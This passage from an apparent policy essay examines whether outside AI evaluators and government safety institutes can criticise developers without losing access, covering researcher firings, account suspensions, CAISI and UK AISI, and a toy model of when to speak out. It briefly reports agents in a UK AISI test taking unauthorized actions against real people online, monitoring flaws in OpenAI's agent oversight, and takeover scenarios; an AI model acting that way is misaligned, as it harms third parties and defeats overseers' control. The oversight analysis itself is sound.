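Korbak and Balesni both said that OpenAI had cited their contact with evaluators. Korbak wrote that the company told him verbally, without details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in the post, which The Indian Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni said that OpenAI accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organizations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. All three fired researchers deny sharing confidential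 information outside the company.

Neither man accepted that contact with evaluators was the real reason. Balesni called the firings pretextual, and Korbak believed that OpenAI had fired him for warning, over several months, that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Wang said OpenAI fired her for opening an executive's email, using access she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier.

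OpenAI said an internal investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement carried by Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said the breach of trust went beyond anything the three had described and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. It also told NPR that they had broken the rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI did not publish specifics, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

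The Wall Street Journal reported some of the missing background. On September 1 The Information, a technology news site, had reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that revealed less of the model's thinking. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Its security staff found that some of the three had set their Signal chats to delete automatically. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

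Outsiders can't tell who is right. If one of the three shared model designs, OpenAI had an ordinary reason to fire that person, but if none of them did, it fired its liaison to the evaluators for talking to them.

In either case, firing an employee is different from retaliating against an evaluator, because employees owe their employer confidentiality, and a company can enforce that while still welcoming outside testers. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to pull back from METR. Instead, it signed a new agreement with METR about six weeks later, even though METR had hired Greenblatt in the meantime. Korbak was unimpressed with the agreement. He said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had overpromised in September by offering "employee-like access", and that the company was quietly walking the promise back.

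Pressure on insiders can still hurt evaluators. In August, METR's team relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers, and people who work with a system every day know which questions an outsider has missed. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that his former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. CNBC reported that Balesni wrote that they also worried the company would search their phones for such messages. Both accounts are secondhand and come from people in a dispute with OpenAI, but the fear is plausible after an inquiry that involved unlocking phones. The three fired researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside organizations so that "no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are," as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

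If an evaluator's contacts stop volunteering information, it keeps all of its formal access but learns less from it. METR declined to comment to NPR on the firings. That was the safe choice for its relationship with OpenAI, but METR may also have known too little about the personnel dispute to say anything useful.

### Account suspensions and the safe-harbor proposal

Researchers outside these partnerships test models through ordinary accounts, which a developer can close. An evaluator that has lost its pre-release access faces the same risk if it wants to keep testing the public version.

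In March 2024 a group of researchers published an open letter asking AI developers to commit to a safe harbor, which would protect people who test their systems in good faith. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed the letter, and its organizers had reviewed the policies of seven leading developers. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), the terms of service at leading companies prohibited outside research on safety and trustworthiness. For example, researchers who jailbroke ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (got past the model's safeguards) to assess threats to national security risked a ban or legal action.

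People who look for security flaws in ordinary software have more protection than people who test AI models. Many software companies promise not to take legal action against them, the field has established norms for reporting flaws, and the US Department of Justice provides some legal protection. At the White House in July 2023, many AI developers agreed to encourage outsiders to discover and report problems. Some later rewarded researchers for finding security flaws, but few did much to support safety research.

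Stanford HAI says that AI companies often block safety research, either through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. Its summary doesn't count the suspensions, so it's hard to say how common they are. A suspension also isn't necessarily punishment for criticism. A researcher who asks a model for help with a weapon, to see whether it refuses, looks a lot like a customer who wants the weapon, and a company may suspend the account before it knows the difference.

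As of February 2025, none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection. A safe harbor would keep a critic's account open, but it would not require a developer to share an unreleased model.

### Why the absence of withdrawals is weak evidence

Six criticisms without a withdrawal of access are weak evidence that criticism doesn't endanger access. If developers withdrew access after one criticism in four, there would still be about an 18 percent chance of seeing no withdrawals in six. That calculation treats the six cases as independent, but four of them involve METR, so the evidence is even weaker than the 18 percent figure implies.

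METR is also the evaluator that a developer would find hardest to drop quietly. It is well known, and by the autumn of 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers had signed a White House accord that encouraged outside evaluation, so ending the relationship then would have been a scandal. A small evaluator has no such protection in a year when outside evaluation gets less attention, and what happens to it is less likely to make the news.

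Outsiders might not notice if a developer withdrew access, since the developer needn't announce it and confidentiality rules can keep the evaluator from mentioning it. For example, METR's list has a gap between early 2023 and August 2024, and readers can't tell whether developers had stopped inviting METR, METR was busy with other work, or the two sides had failed to agree on terms.

Evaluators may also have withheld the criticisms most likely to anger a developer, which would leave the table with those that developers were most likely to forgive. Only one of the six, Apollo's advice about a snapshot, called for a developer to stop something. The other five concerned a model's behavior, a short deadline or a flaw that the company could patch. So there is hardly any evidence on how a developer treats an evaluator that publicly opposes a finished model.

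### What happened to pessimistic stock analysts

Finance offers a much larger sample. Stock analysts publish recommendations to buy or sell a company's shares and forecast its earnings, and they do both better if its managers talk to them. Some managers have complained about low ratings and stopped talking to the analysts who gave them.

Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for this pattern in forecasts. They could not observe private conversations, so they compared the accuracy of an analyst's earnings forecasts with that of other analysts' forecasts, before and after the analyst issued a recommendation. If managers reward a favorable recommendation with information, the analyst's next forecasts should improve. The sample was roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002, according to the University of Washington's *Stock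 analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006).

Analysts who issued more favorable recommendations improved more in accuracy than those who issued less favorable ones. Chen and Matsumoto took this as a sign that managers were giving the friendlier analysts more information. Comparing each analyst's accuracy before and after the recommendation helps, because an analyst who is simply better at the job will be better in both periods. But the comparison doesn't exclude the possibility that some analysts came to understand a business well and became both more positive about it and more accurate, with no help from managers.

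Green, Jame and colleagues (2015), who studied analysts' access to managers through investor conferences, classed this approach as an indirect measure of access. A change in forecast accuracy is also hard to convert into even a rough number of lost meetings, so the finding is better evidence that managers favor some analysts over others than of how much access a pessimistic analyst loses.

A related paper, *Playing Favorites*, examined earnings calls, on which managers present results and take questions from analysts. Companies that disproportionately called on analysts with favorable views tended to perform worse afterwards. Managers seem to have favored these analysts most when they had bad news to hide. If AI developers behave similarly, they would restrict critics most when a model is most worrying, so easy access to safer models in the past would be a poor guide to whether critics would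 get access to that model.

Analysts are an imperfect comparison for AI evaluators. The penalty for criticism could be harsher in AI, because an analyst whom managers ignore can still read a company's public accounts, while an evaluator without pre-release access has no unreleased model to test. But a well-known evaluator has some bargaining power that a single analyst lacks, since a large company has plenty of analysts to choose from and a developer that wants a credible outside assessment has only a few evaluators.

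The analyst research may be most useful for its method. Managers could favor friendly analysts without formally excluding anyone, and researchers needed thousands of recommendations to detect the favoritism. METR's list of model evaluations is far too short for that kind of analysis. AI also has no equivalent of the earnings announcement, which reveals whose forecast was right. But evaluators could record how many days they had with each model, which of their questions the developer answered and which topics it excluded. A few years of such records, pooled across evaluators, would show whether access tends to shrink after a critical report, even if no developer openly shuts anyone out.

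## Are government safety institutes freer to dissent?

Government safety institutes should be in a better position than METR or Apollo to tell a developer that its model isn't ready. A developer that stops inviting a nonprofit evaluator risks some bad publicity, but one that stops cooperating with a government offends an institution that buys its products, regulates its business and can sometimes block its sales. However, a minister or president may want an institute to keep quiet even when the developer would put up with the criticism.

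### Access by agreement

Neither of the two main institutes can require developers to provide a model. CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, already had voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from CAISI's parent agency, NIST, the parties had also renegotiated the older agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the president's AI action plan.

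CAISI's access looks good. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers frequently gave it versions with weakened or missing safeguards. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. However, the announcement describes the results as information for government and a way to encourage "voluntary product improvements." It doesn't mention any right for CAISI to publish or any power to hold a model back. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to act on CAISI's findings. It also reports that Commerce removed a section of its website about the new agreements without explanation.

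UK AISI, part of the UK's technology ministry, is in much the same legal position. It has no regulatory powers and relies on developers' cooperation. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, called for a regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?* reported that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has defended the voluntary system but would consider mandatory testing if existing mechanisms failed. That possibility gives UK AISI some informal leverage, since a developer that openly refused to cooperate would strengthen the case for a law.

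In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that created a second voluntary route for testing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) allows developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities before they share it with other trusted partners. The relevant section does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that an earlier version proposed 90 days and that the White House postponed the signing over concerns about American competitiveness.

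The order doesn't name CAISI. It has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models qualify, using a classified test, and officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate." The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch its mistakes. The paper proposes bringing in federally funded research centers, which don't depend on developers' money, though the agencies would still make the final decision. Even then, the process would mostly produce private advice to officials.

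### When developers held back

The UK institute has had trouble getting voluntary access before. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given it early access to their newest models, months after developers at the Bletchley Park summit had backed government testing. The companies mostly cited practical problems. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that testing before release was hard to put into practice. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that companies couldn't go through a separate process in every country and that Meta's main relationship was with the US institute. Anthropic gave the UK institute access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model launched that June.

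In August 2025, 60 UK parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment it had made at the 2024 Seoul summit. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without promptly publishing details of its safety tests, and the parliamentarians wanted to know which outside bodies had taken part. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that its testers, including UK AISI, had checked Gemini 2.5. In its reply, Google did not say whether they had done so before or after the launch.

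Relations seem to have improved since then. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. As Transformer pointed out, neither lists any from CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, but the public can't see what it contributed.

### What UK AISI published in August 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has published findings that embarrassed both itself and two of its most important partners. From July 25 to 28, 2026, it ran a cybersecurity evaluation 122 times with agents based on several models. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people and organizations on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose misuse filters were off. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.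 The attempts failed and caused no known harm, according to a passage from the institute's technical paper that Willison (2026) quoted on August 5.

The institute named both models and gave a count for each. METR had tried not to invite this kind of comparison in its Frontier Risk Report. The counts are a fair ranking only if the two models had a similar number of runs in similar conditions. Even so, readers learned something specific and unflattering about a named product while it was still current.

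However, it was easier for the institute to be candid in this case than it looks. Its own test had gone wrong, and keeping that secret would have been far more damaging if one of the targets had found out. Both developers had already released the models, so the institute had no launch to oppose, and it could describe what the agents did without saying whether either model should be on the market.

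UK AISI's broader publications are easier still for developers to accept, because no single company has much reason to be offended by a weakness they all share. Its first trends report, in December 2025, covered more than 30 models and concluded that testers could bypass the safeguards of every one, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The report also recognized developers' progress, since bypassing the safeguards took testers 40 times longer than it had two years before.

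### The power to stop a model

The US government can restrict access to a model, and did so in June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and to prevent foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic then disabled access to both, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). The order rested on export-control law, so it required no agreement with Anthropic or finding from CAISI. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that Commerce had apparently acted on a tip from another company about a loophole in the models' cybersecurity restrictions.

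CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. Transformer nevertheless concluded that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it described as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic to restore access.

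CAISI's private dissent is potentially much more valuable than METR's because CAISI can, at least in principle, warn the person who has the power to shut a model off, and a nonprofit can't. But officials can also stop a model that the testers consider safe, or allow one that they consider dangerous. In June, outsiders couldn't tell whether CAISI's staff agreed with the order, because the White House had reportedly already put CAISI's public reports on hold.

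### CAISI goes quiet

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported on June 9 that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the new executive order. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing the results inside government. A White House spokeswoman answered only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was reportedly one of the officials behind the instruction. Three weeks after the report, Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser in a letter to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible," according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

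The pause had at least one exception. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The assessment found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Khanna, a Democratic congressman, cited the assessment in an August letter to Lutnick and complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the president's AI action plan had called for such work (Khanna, 2026).

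The government may prefer to publish bad news about foreign models, which would fit the Kimi K3 assessment but wouldn't explain why findings on Chinese propaganda disappeared too. The Wall Street Journal linked the pause to worries about misuse of advanced models, and Gizmodo's summary of the Journal's report also described a fight inside the administration over who should review those models. Either could have led officials to stop the reports without any wish to protect a particular developer, but the public would still be unable to use the unpublished findings.

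Some work involving CAISI still gets published. In October 2026, Scale AI, a private company, published a chemistry benchmark it had built with the center and results for roughly 30 frontier models. The models usually answered questions even when they recognized that the answers could serve a harmful purpose, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But Scale, rather than CAISI, announced the results, and a commercial partner is a poor substitute for a government tester that can publish under its own name.

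### Ministers, budgets and industrial policy

A government can also influence what its testers say by choosing who leads them. In April 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job of CAISI director after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realized he used to work for Anthropic. But in Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), a Commerce official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had gone in another direction. His replacement, Fall, resigned in July after three months, which the department confirmed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

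By November the center had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but still no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. According to the AP story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), some critics feared that the center would alter or mute its findings to please the industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more prominence and money.

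If the Post was right about Burns, his removal complicates the usual worry that governments protect AI companies. It would suggest that ties to Anthropic were a liability for a director, while criticism of Anthropic might have been welcome. An institute under that pressure could be too harsh on one company and too lenient with its rivals, so readers couldn't correct for the bias by assuming that every government report is a little too lenient.

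Industrial policy adds a more predictable pressure. When Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in 2025, he promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards," and the Commerce Department told the new center to enhance American AI innovation as well as evaluate it. An official who concludes that an American flagship model should stay off the market therefore has to argue against part of the center's mission. According to Transformer, some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI out of Commerce, partly because the department's main purpose is economic growth.

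CAISI's small budget also makes it easy to neglect. The Associated Press put the budget at $10 million, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer put it at $15 million, including half of a two-year loan, and reported that UK AISI has almost six times the budget and more than three times the staff. Both comparisons imply that UK AISI spends between $80 million and $90 million a year. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its existing role into law. That would make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish the center, but legal permanence would not by itself give CAISI a right to publish.

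UK AISI has had less visible turmoil, but it isn't insulated from politics either. In 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on cyberattacks and other hostile uses of AI. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. These connections help its findings reach people with power, but they also keep its leaders close to a government that wants AI companies to invest in the UK. No case of ministers blocking one of its findings has come to light, though the public probably wouldn't know if a minister had done so quietly.

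### Institutes with little leverage

Most countries have little to offer developers or threaten them with. Clegg's reply in 2024 suggests that a company that wants to deal with only one or two governments will choose the ones that matter most to its business. Smaller institutes then depend on the larger ones for access, as well as on the developers.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined how ten institutes divided the work in three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025 in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. France and Australia also ran tests, though they weren't among the leaders. Kenya's institute annotated answers in Kiswahili and later designed new tests for fraud, phishing and impersonation. The records contain no case of Kenya's or Canada's institute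 running a model itself. Canada is a wealthy country, so wealth alone doesn't explain the division of work. It is unclear from the records whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles or had no alternative.

An institute in Kenya's position can disagree with an interpretation, but it can't easily rerun a test and publish a conflicting result. This mattered in the third exercise, where automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's institute had the language skills to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but the scoring tools belonged to the institutes in charge. However, an institute without early access has none to lose, so it can criticize a model that is already on sale if its own government and the larger institutes don't object.

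### Compared with nonprofits

The table compares the positions of nonprofit evaluators and government institutes. Its entries on the consequences of refusal are judgments, because no major developer has recently broken with either institute in public.

| | Nonprofits such as METR and Apollo | UK AISI | CAISI, now CAISSI | Institutes with little leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to a developer of refusing them | Some lost credibility | Lost credibility and a stronger case for mandatory testing | Trouble with a government that can restrict exports | Very little |
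| Secrecy | Confidentiality terms with each developer | Commercial confidentiality and national security | The same, with some testing in classified settings | Terms set partly by the institutes that lead joint tests |
| Political exposure | Low, though donors may have preferences | Ministers control its remit and budget | High: the White House has intervened in its leadership and publications | Varies by country |
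| Ability to speak | Sometimes needs the developer's approval | Has published critical findings about named models | Few public findings since June 2026 | Free to comment, but often without its own test results |

Government institutes are harder for a developer to punish, but that hasn't made them reliably freer to dissent. UK AISI is probably better placed than its US counterpart, CAISI, because it has published damaging results about leading American models and kept working with their developers. It may help that the companies are foreign, since British ministers have less reason to protect Anthropic's or OpenAI's reputation than they would a national champion's. CAISI is in the opposite position, because most of the models it tests come from companies that the US government is counting on to beat China.

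Neither institute is known to have publicly opposed a major developer from its own country releasing a finished model. An official who did so would be contradicting the company and perhaps the government's economic policy. METR might lose its access to models if it published a critical report, but no minister could order it to take the report down.

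## When should an evaluator speak now rather than protect future access?

An evaluator that is free to publish still has to decide whether warning about one model is worth the risk of never testing the next one. The decision depends largely on how soon AI could do serious harm, and on whether the evaluator would ever use the access it is protecting to raise an objection.

### The case for waiting

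Future models will probably be more dangerous than today's. In its Frontier Risk Report, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the coming months, and it tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. An evaluator that loses access in May for speaking out about a moderate risk can't investigate a severe one in November. METR made concessions to the four companies, but it also got more direct access to non-public information than in earlier evaluations.

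Continued access can also reveal things that outsiders couldn't find. Late in 2026, METR published an investigation of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. Someone who looked only at released models could still have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace hadn't changed. Anthropic redacted some of the key findings, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, but the public learned the main result. More findings may follow, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says METR will publish the results of its risk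 assessments under its new employee-like access.

Private advice can bring fixes without a public fight. For example, OpenAI patched the monitoring flaws that METR and Redwood found, though the evaluators hadn't verified the patches, according to Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026).

Finally, a developer might replace a critic with a weaker evaluator. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was its business partner Accenture, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Nobody has shown that Accenture's work is lenient. But if METR left, Anthropic could still truthfully say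 that it had an embedded outside evaluator.

### The case for speaking

Waiting makes sense only if the evaluator will have time to use the access it preserves. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that an out-of-control swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. Christiano was head of safety at CAISI until 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but he was speaking for himself. He thinks developers should probably slow down now. His lectures were about AI risk in general rather than evaluators' access, but if he is right, a warning that an evaluator holds back until 2029 may come too late.

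Silence can also lend a developer credibility. METR had to clarify in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its 2023 pilots weren't audits. Critics of voluntary evaluation go further and argue that an evaluator is doing unpaid public relations if it privately dislikes a release but says nothing and lets the developer advertise its involvement.

Critics also doubt that access is worth much if the evaluator never uses it to dissent. A developer that has seen an evaluator stay quiet about several bad results has little reason to fear the next bad result. Kleinman (2009), in *Tough choices for agencies expelled from Darfur*, raised a similar worry about aid agencies working under a hostile government, asking when their work becomes "so neutered that it simply serves as a political tool."

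METR could fairly reply that it already speaks publicly. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, testified to a Senate subcommittee about the attack on Hugging Face. He said policymakers needed "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). But a developer can more easily tolerate testimony about what its agents did in July than a demand that it cancel a launch.

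### A simple model

A small model makes the trade-off easier to see. It is purely illustrative, because nobody has measured these quantities and the numbers are just convenient ones. It has four parts:

- *b* is the expected benefit of speaking now.
- *q* is the added chance that speaking permanently costs the evaluator its access.
- *v* is the value of each future evaluation.
- *g* is the chance that each further evaluation takes place, given that the previous one did.

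The next evaluation happens with probability g, the one after that with probability g², and so on. The expected number of future evaluations is therefore g + g² + g³ + …, which adds up to g/(1−g). Speaking puts all of them at risk with probability q, so it is worthwhile if

b > q × v × g/(1−g).

Suppose q is 0.5, v is 1 and g is 0.8. The evaluator can expect 0.8/0.2 = 4 more evaluations, so the threshold for speaking is 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2. If speaking would do 1.2 units of good, the evaluator should stay silent, even though that is more than one evaluation is worth.

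If the numbers are the same for the next model, the evaluator will stay silent again, and it will do the same with every model after that. Suppose 0.6 of an evaluation's value comes from the chance to warn the public, and 0.4 comes from things the evaluator does anyway, such as reporting flaws privately and publishing measurements. An evaluator that always postpones its warning never gets the 0.6 that its earlier calculation included, so it should count only 0.4 for each evaluation. This lowers the threshold to 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 = 0.8, and the evaluator should speak.

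The evaluator also has its own interests, since it could lose staff, donations and prestige if it lost access. If it counts that loss as L = 1, the threshold rises by q × L = 0.5, from 0.8 to 1.3, and it stays silent after all. In this example, a warning worth between 0.8 and 1.3 is good for the public but bad for the organization. Its leaders might not notice the conflict, since the public's loss and the organization's loss both feel like reasons to protect access.

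The threshold is very sensitive to g. With the other starting values unchanged, it is 0.5 if g is 0.5 and 4.5 if g is 0.9. A high g seems realistic for METR and Anthropic, because METR published reviews of two of Anthropic's sabotage risk reports, in October 2025 and March 2026. An evaluator with a secure relationship therefore has the most to lose by speaking, though it often knows the most.

Strictly, v should be the value of an evaluation beyond what a replacement evaluator would provide. If the replacement would do half as well, the threshold falls from 2 to 1, which is low enough to justify the warning. So an evaluator that stays quiet because its replacement would be worse should have some idea of how much worse.

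### Where the model is too simple

The model relies on three assumptions that are not quite right: a lost relationship never recovers, every future evaluation is equally valuable, and the evaluator must either say everything or say nothing. The table shows how the threshold changes when the first two are relaxed, starting from q = 0.5, v = 1 and g = 0.8.

| Assumption | Threshold | Speak if b = 1.2? |
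|---|---|---|
| Permanent loss, equal stakes | 2 | No |
| The evaluator misses one evaluation, then returns | 0.4 | Yes |
| It misses four, then returns | 1.18 | Yes, barely |
| It misses five, then returns | 1.34 | No |
| Permanent loss, each later evaluation worth 10 percent more than the one before | 3.33 | No |
| Permanent loss, each later evaluation worth 20 percent less | 1.11 | Yes, barely |

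Speaking out is much easier to justify if the loss of access is temporary. It may be, even though an angry developer will probably describe any break as final. The developer's leaders may change, or it may need a credible evaluator after an accident. However, the evaluator might regain access only by accepting stricter confidentiality, which would make its later work less valuable.

The threshold for speaking now can rise or fall if later evaluations matter more or less than the current one. If models are becoming more dangerous, later evaluations are worth more, and the evaluator has a stronger reason to wait. But if each evaluation were worth at least 25 percent more than the last, their total value in this example would be unlimited, and no warning would be important enough to justify risking access. This absurd result arises because the model leaves out timing. A future evaluation is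 valuable only while people can still act on the result. If harm is near, or if AI research speeds up enough that each warning leaves less time to respond, later evaluations could be worth less even though the models are more dangerous. METR's forecast of rising risk therefore supports waiting only if the world will still be able to slow down or fix the problem later.

The least realistic assumption may be that an evaluator must either openly oppose a release or say nothing. Suppose a milder statement would do 0.8 units of good and carry only a 0.1 chance of permanent exclusion. Exclusion would mean losing 4 units of future good, so the expected loss would be 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, leaving a net gain of 0.4. Openly opposing the release would do more good, 1.2 units, but its expected loss would be 2, leaving a net loss of 0.8.

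An evaluator can make such a statement by publishing evidence without a verdict. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) recommends something close to this, though mainly for scientific rather than diplomatic reasons. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks the study of how humans might lose control of AI is too immature for evaluators to certify companies' safety claims. She recommends that they publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions. She adds that this would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring evaluators that are too friendly.

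Publishing evidence without a verdict has drawbacks as a form of dissent. Few legislators can read a set of transcripts and conclude that a launch should stop. Developers also have better grounds to redact evidence, which may contain trade secrets, than to redact an opinion. When Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from METR's report, readers could no longer check that part of the argument, so METR's judgment was the best guide they had.

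An individual can also say a little more than the organization does. Cotra said publicly that, on her reading of the same report and Anthropic's safety policy, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Her remark was pointed, and Anthropic had just given her colleagues deep access, but she didn't call on the company to stop anything.

An evaluator's statement is most valuable when nobody else has the evidence. Sometimes the evaluator doesn't need to speak because somebody else can. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's November agreements but said they did not meet Sam Altman's pledge. Anyone could compare the pledge with the announcement, so METR would have added little by making the same complaint.

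### Saving dissent for the worst cases

An evaluator that stays silent today may still speak later. The discount from 1 to 0.4 assumed that it would postpone every warning forever, but some warnings are worth more than others. With the starting values, a warning worth 3 would exceed the threshold of 2. If the evaluator would really speak in such a case, it is right to count some of the value of future dissent.

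Suppose the cases in which the evaluator would speak account for half of the 0.6. It can then count 0.3 for future warnings and 0.4 for its other work, or 0.7 in all. The threshold becomes 0.5 × 0.7 × 4 = 1.4, so the evaluator can reasonably stay silent about a warning worth 1.2. It can let a moderately bad release pass on these grounds only if it really would speak out about a terrible one.

When an evaluator saves public dissent for serious problems, a developer that expects it to speak up has a reason to fix them first. Because the evaluator rarely objects in public, journalists and officials are also more likely to pay attention when it does.

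When each model is more capable than the last, an evaluator that saves its objection for a worse one can put it off indefinitely, because there will always be a more dangerous model next year. To tell patience from endless postponement, the evaluator has to decide in advance what would make it speak.

### Why an announced rule is different

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which visits prisoners and helps civilians in wars, depends on warring parties for access and normally keeps quiet about what its staff see. Since 1981 it has had guidelines on when it will depart from confidentiality. The later version, *Action by the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2005), explains that the ICRC published the guidelines so that authorities would understand its methods and, as far as possible, be able to predict them.

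The ICRC starts with confidential talks, and it treats confidentiality as conditional on the authorities taking its recommendations seriously. If the talks fail, it has three further options. The right-hand column of the table lists suggested actions for an AI evaluator at each stage.

| Stage | What the ICRC does | What an AI evaluator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential talks | Raises the violation with those responsible | Report the problem to the developer |
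| Discreet outside pressure | Shares its concerns with governments or others who have influence and will keep them confidential | Brief a government safety institute in confidence |
| Statement about the talks | Says publicly that the talks or the response are inadequate, without giving details | Say that the developer has not addressed a serious concern |
| Public condemnation | States that a party has broken humanitarian law | Oppose the release and give reasons |

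The ICRC publicly condemns a party only if four conditions hold. The violations must be major, and either repeated or likely to be repeated. Its delegates must have seen them, or have reliable and verifiable sources. Confidential talks, and any discreet outside pressure, must have failed. Finally, publicity must be in the interest of the people affected.

An evaluator that decides case by case whether to speak weighs an immediate loss of access against an uncertain benefit, usually while its staff are exhausted and on good terms with people at the developer. If it instead publishes a rule for when it will speak, and does so when no launch is at stake, it can consider the whole series of models. The developer then knows what to fix before the evaluator's deadline. A developer that granted access on those terms would also look worse if it retaliated against the evaluator for following them.

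An evaluator with such a rule may lose access at the start rather than after it speaks out, because a developer that dislikes the rule can refuse access or hire an evaluator without one. Learning this early is still useful to the evaluator, because access that depends on silence would never have supported a public warning.

A rule about when to speak also works only if the evaluator follows it when its conditions are met. With the starting values, speaking brings a benefit of 1.2 and a loss of 2, for a net loss of 0.8, so the evaluator will be tempted to find an exception. It will keep its promise only if breaking it would bring a loss greater than 0.8, for instance in trust. Publishing the rule can create that loss, because outsiders can then tell when the evaluator has broken its word. But if the test results are secret, they may never find out that the conditions were met.

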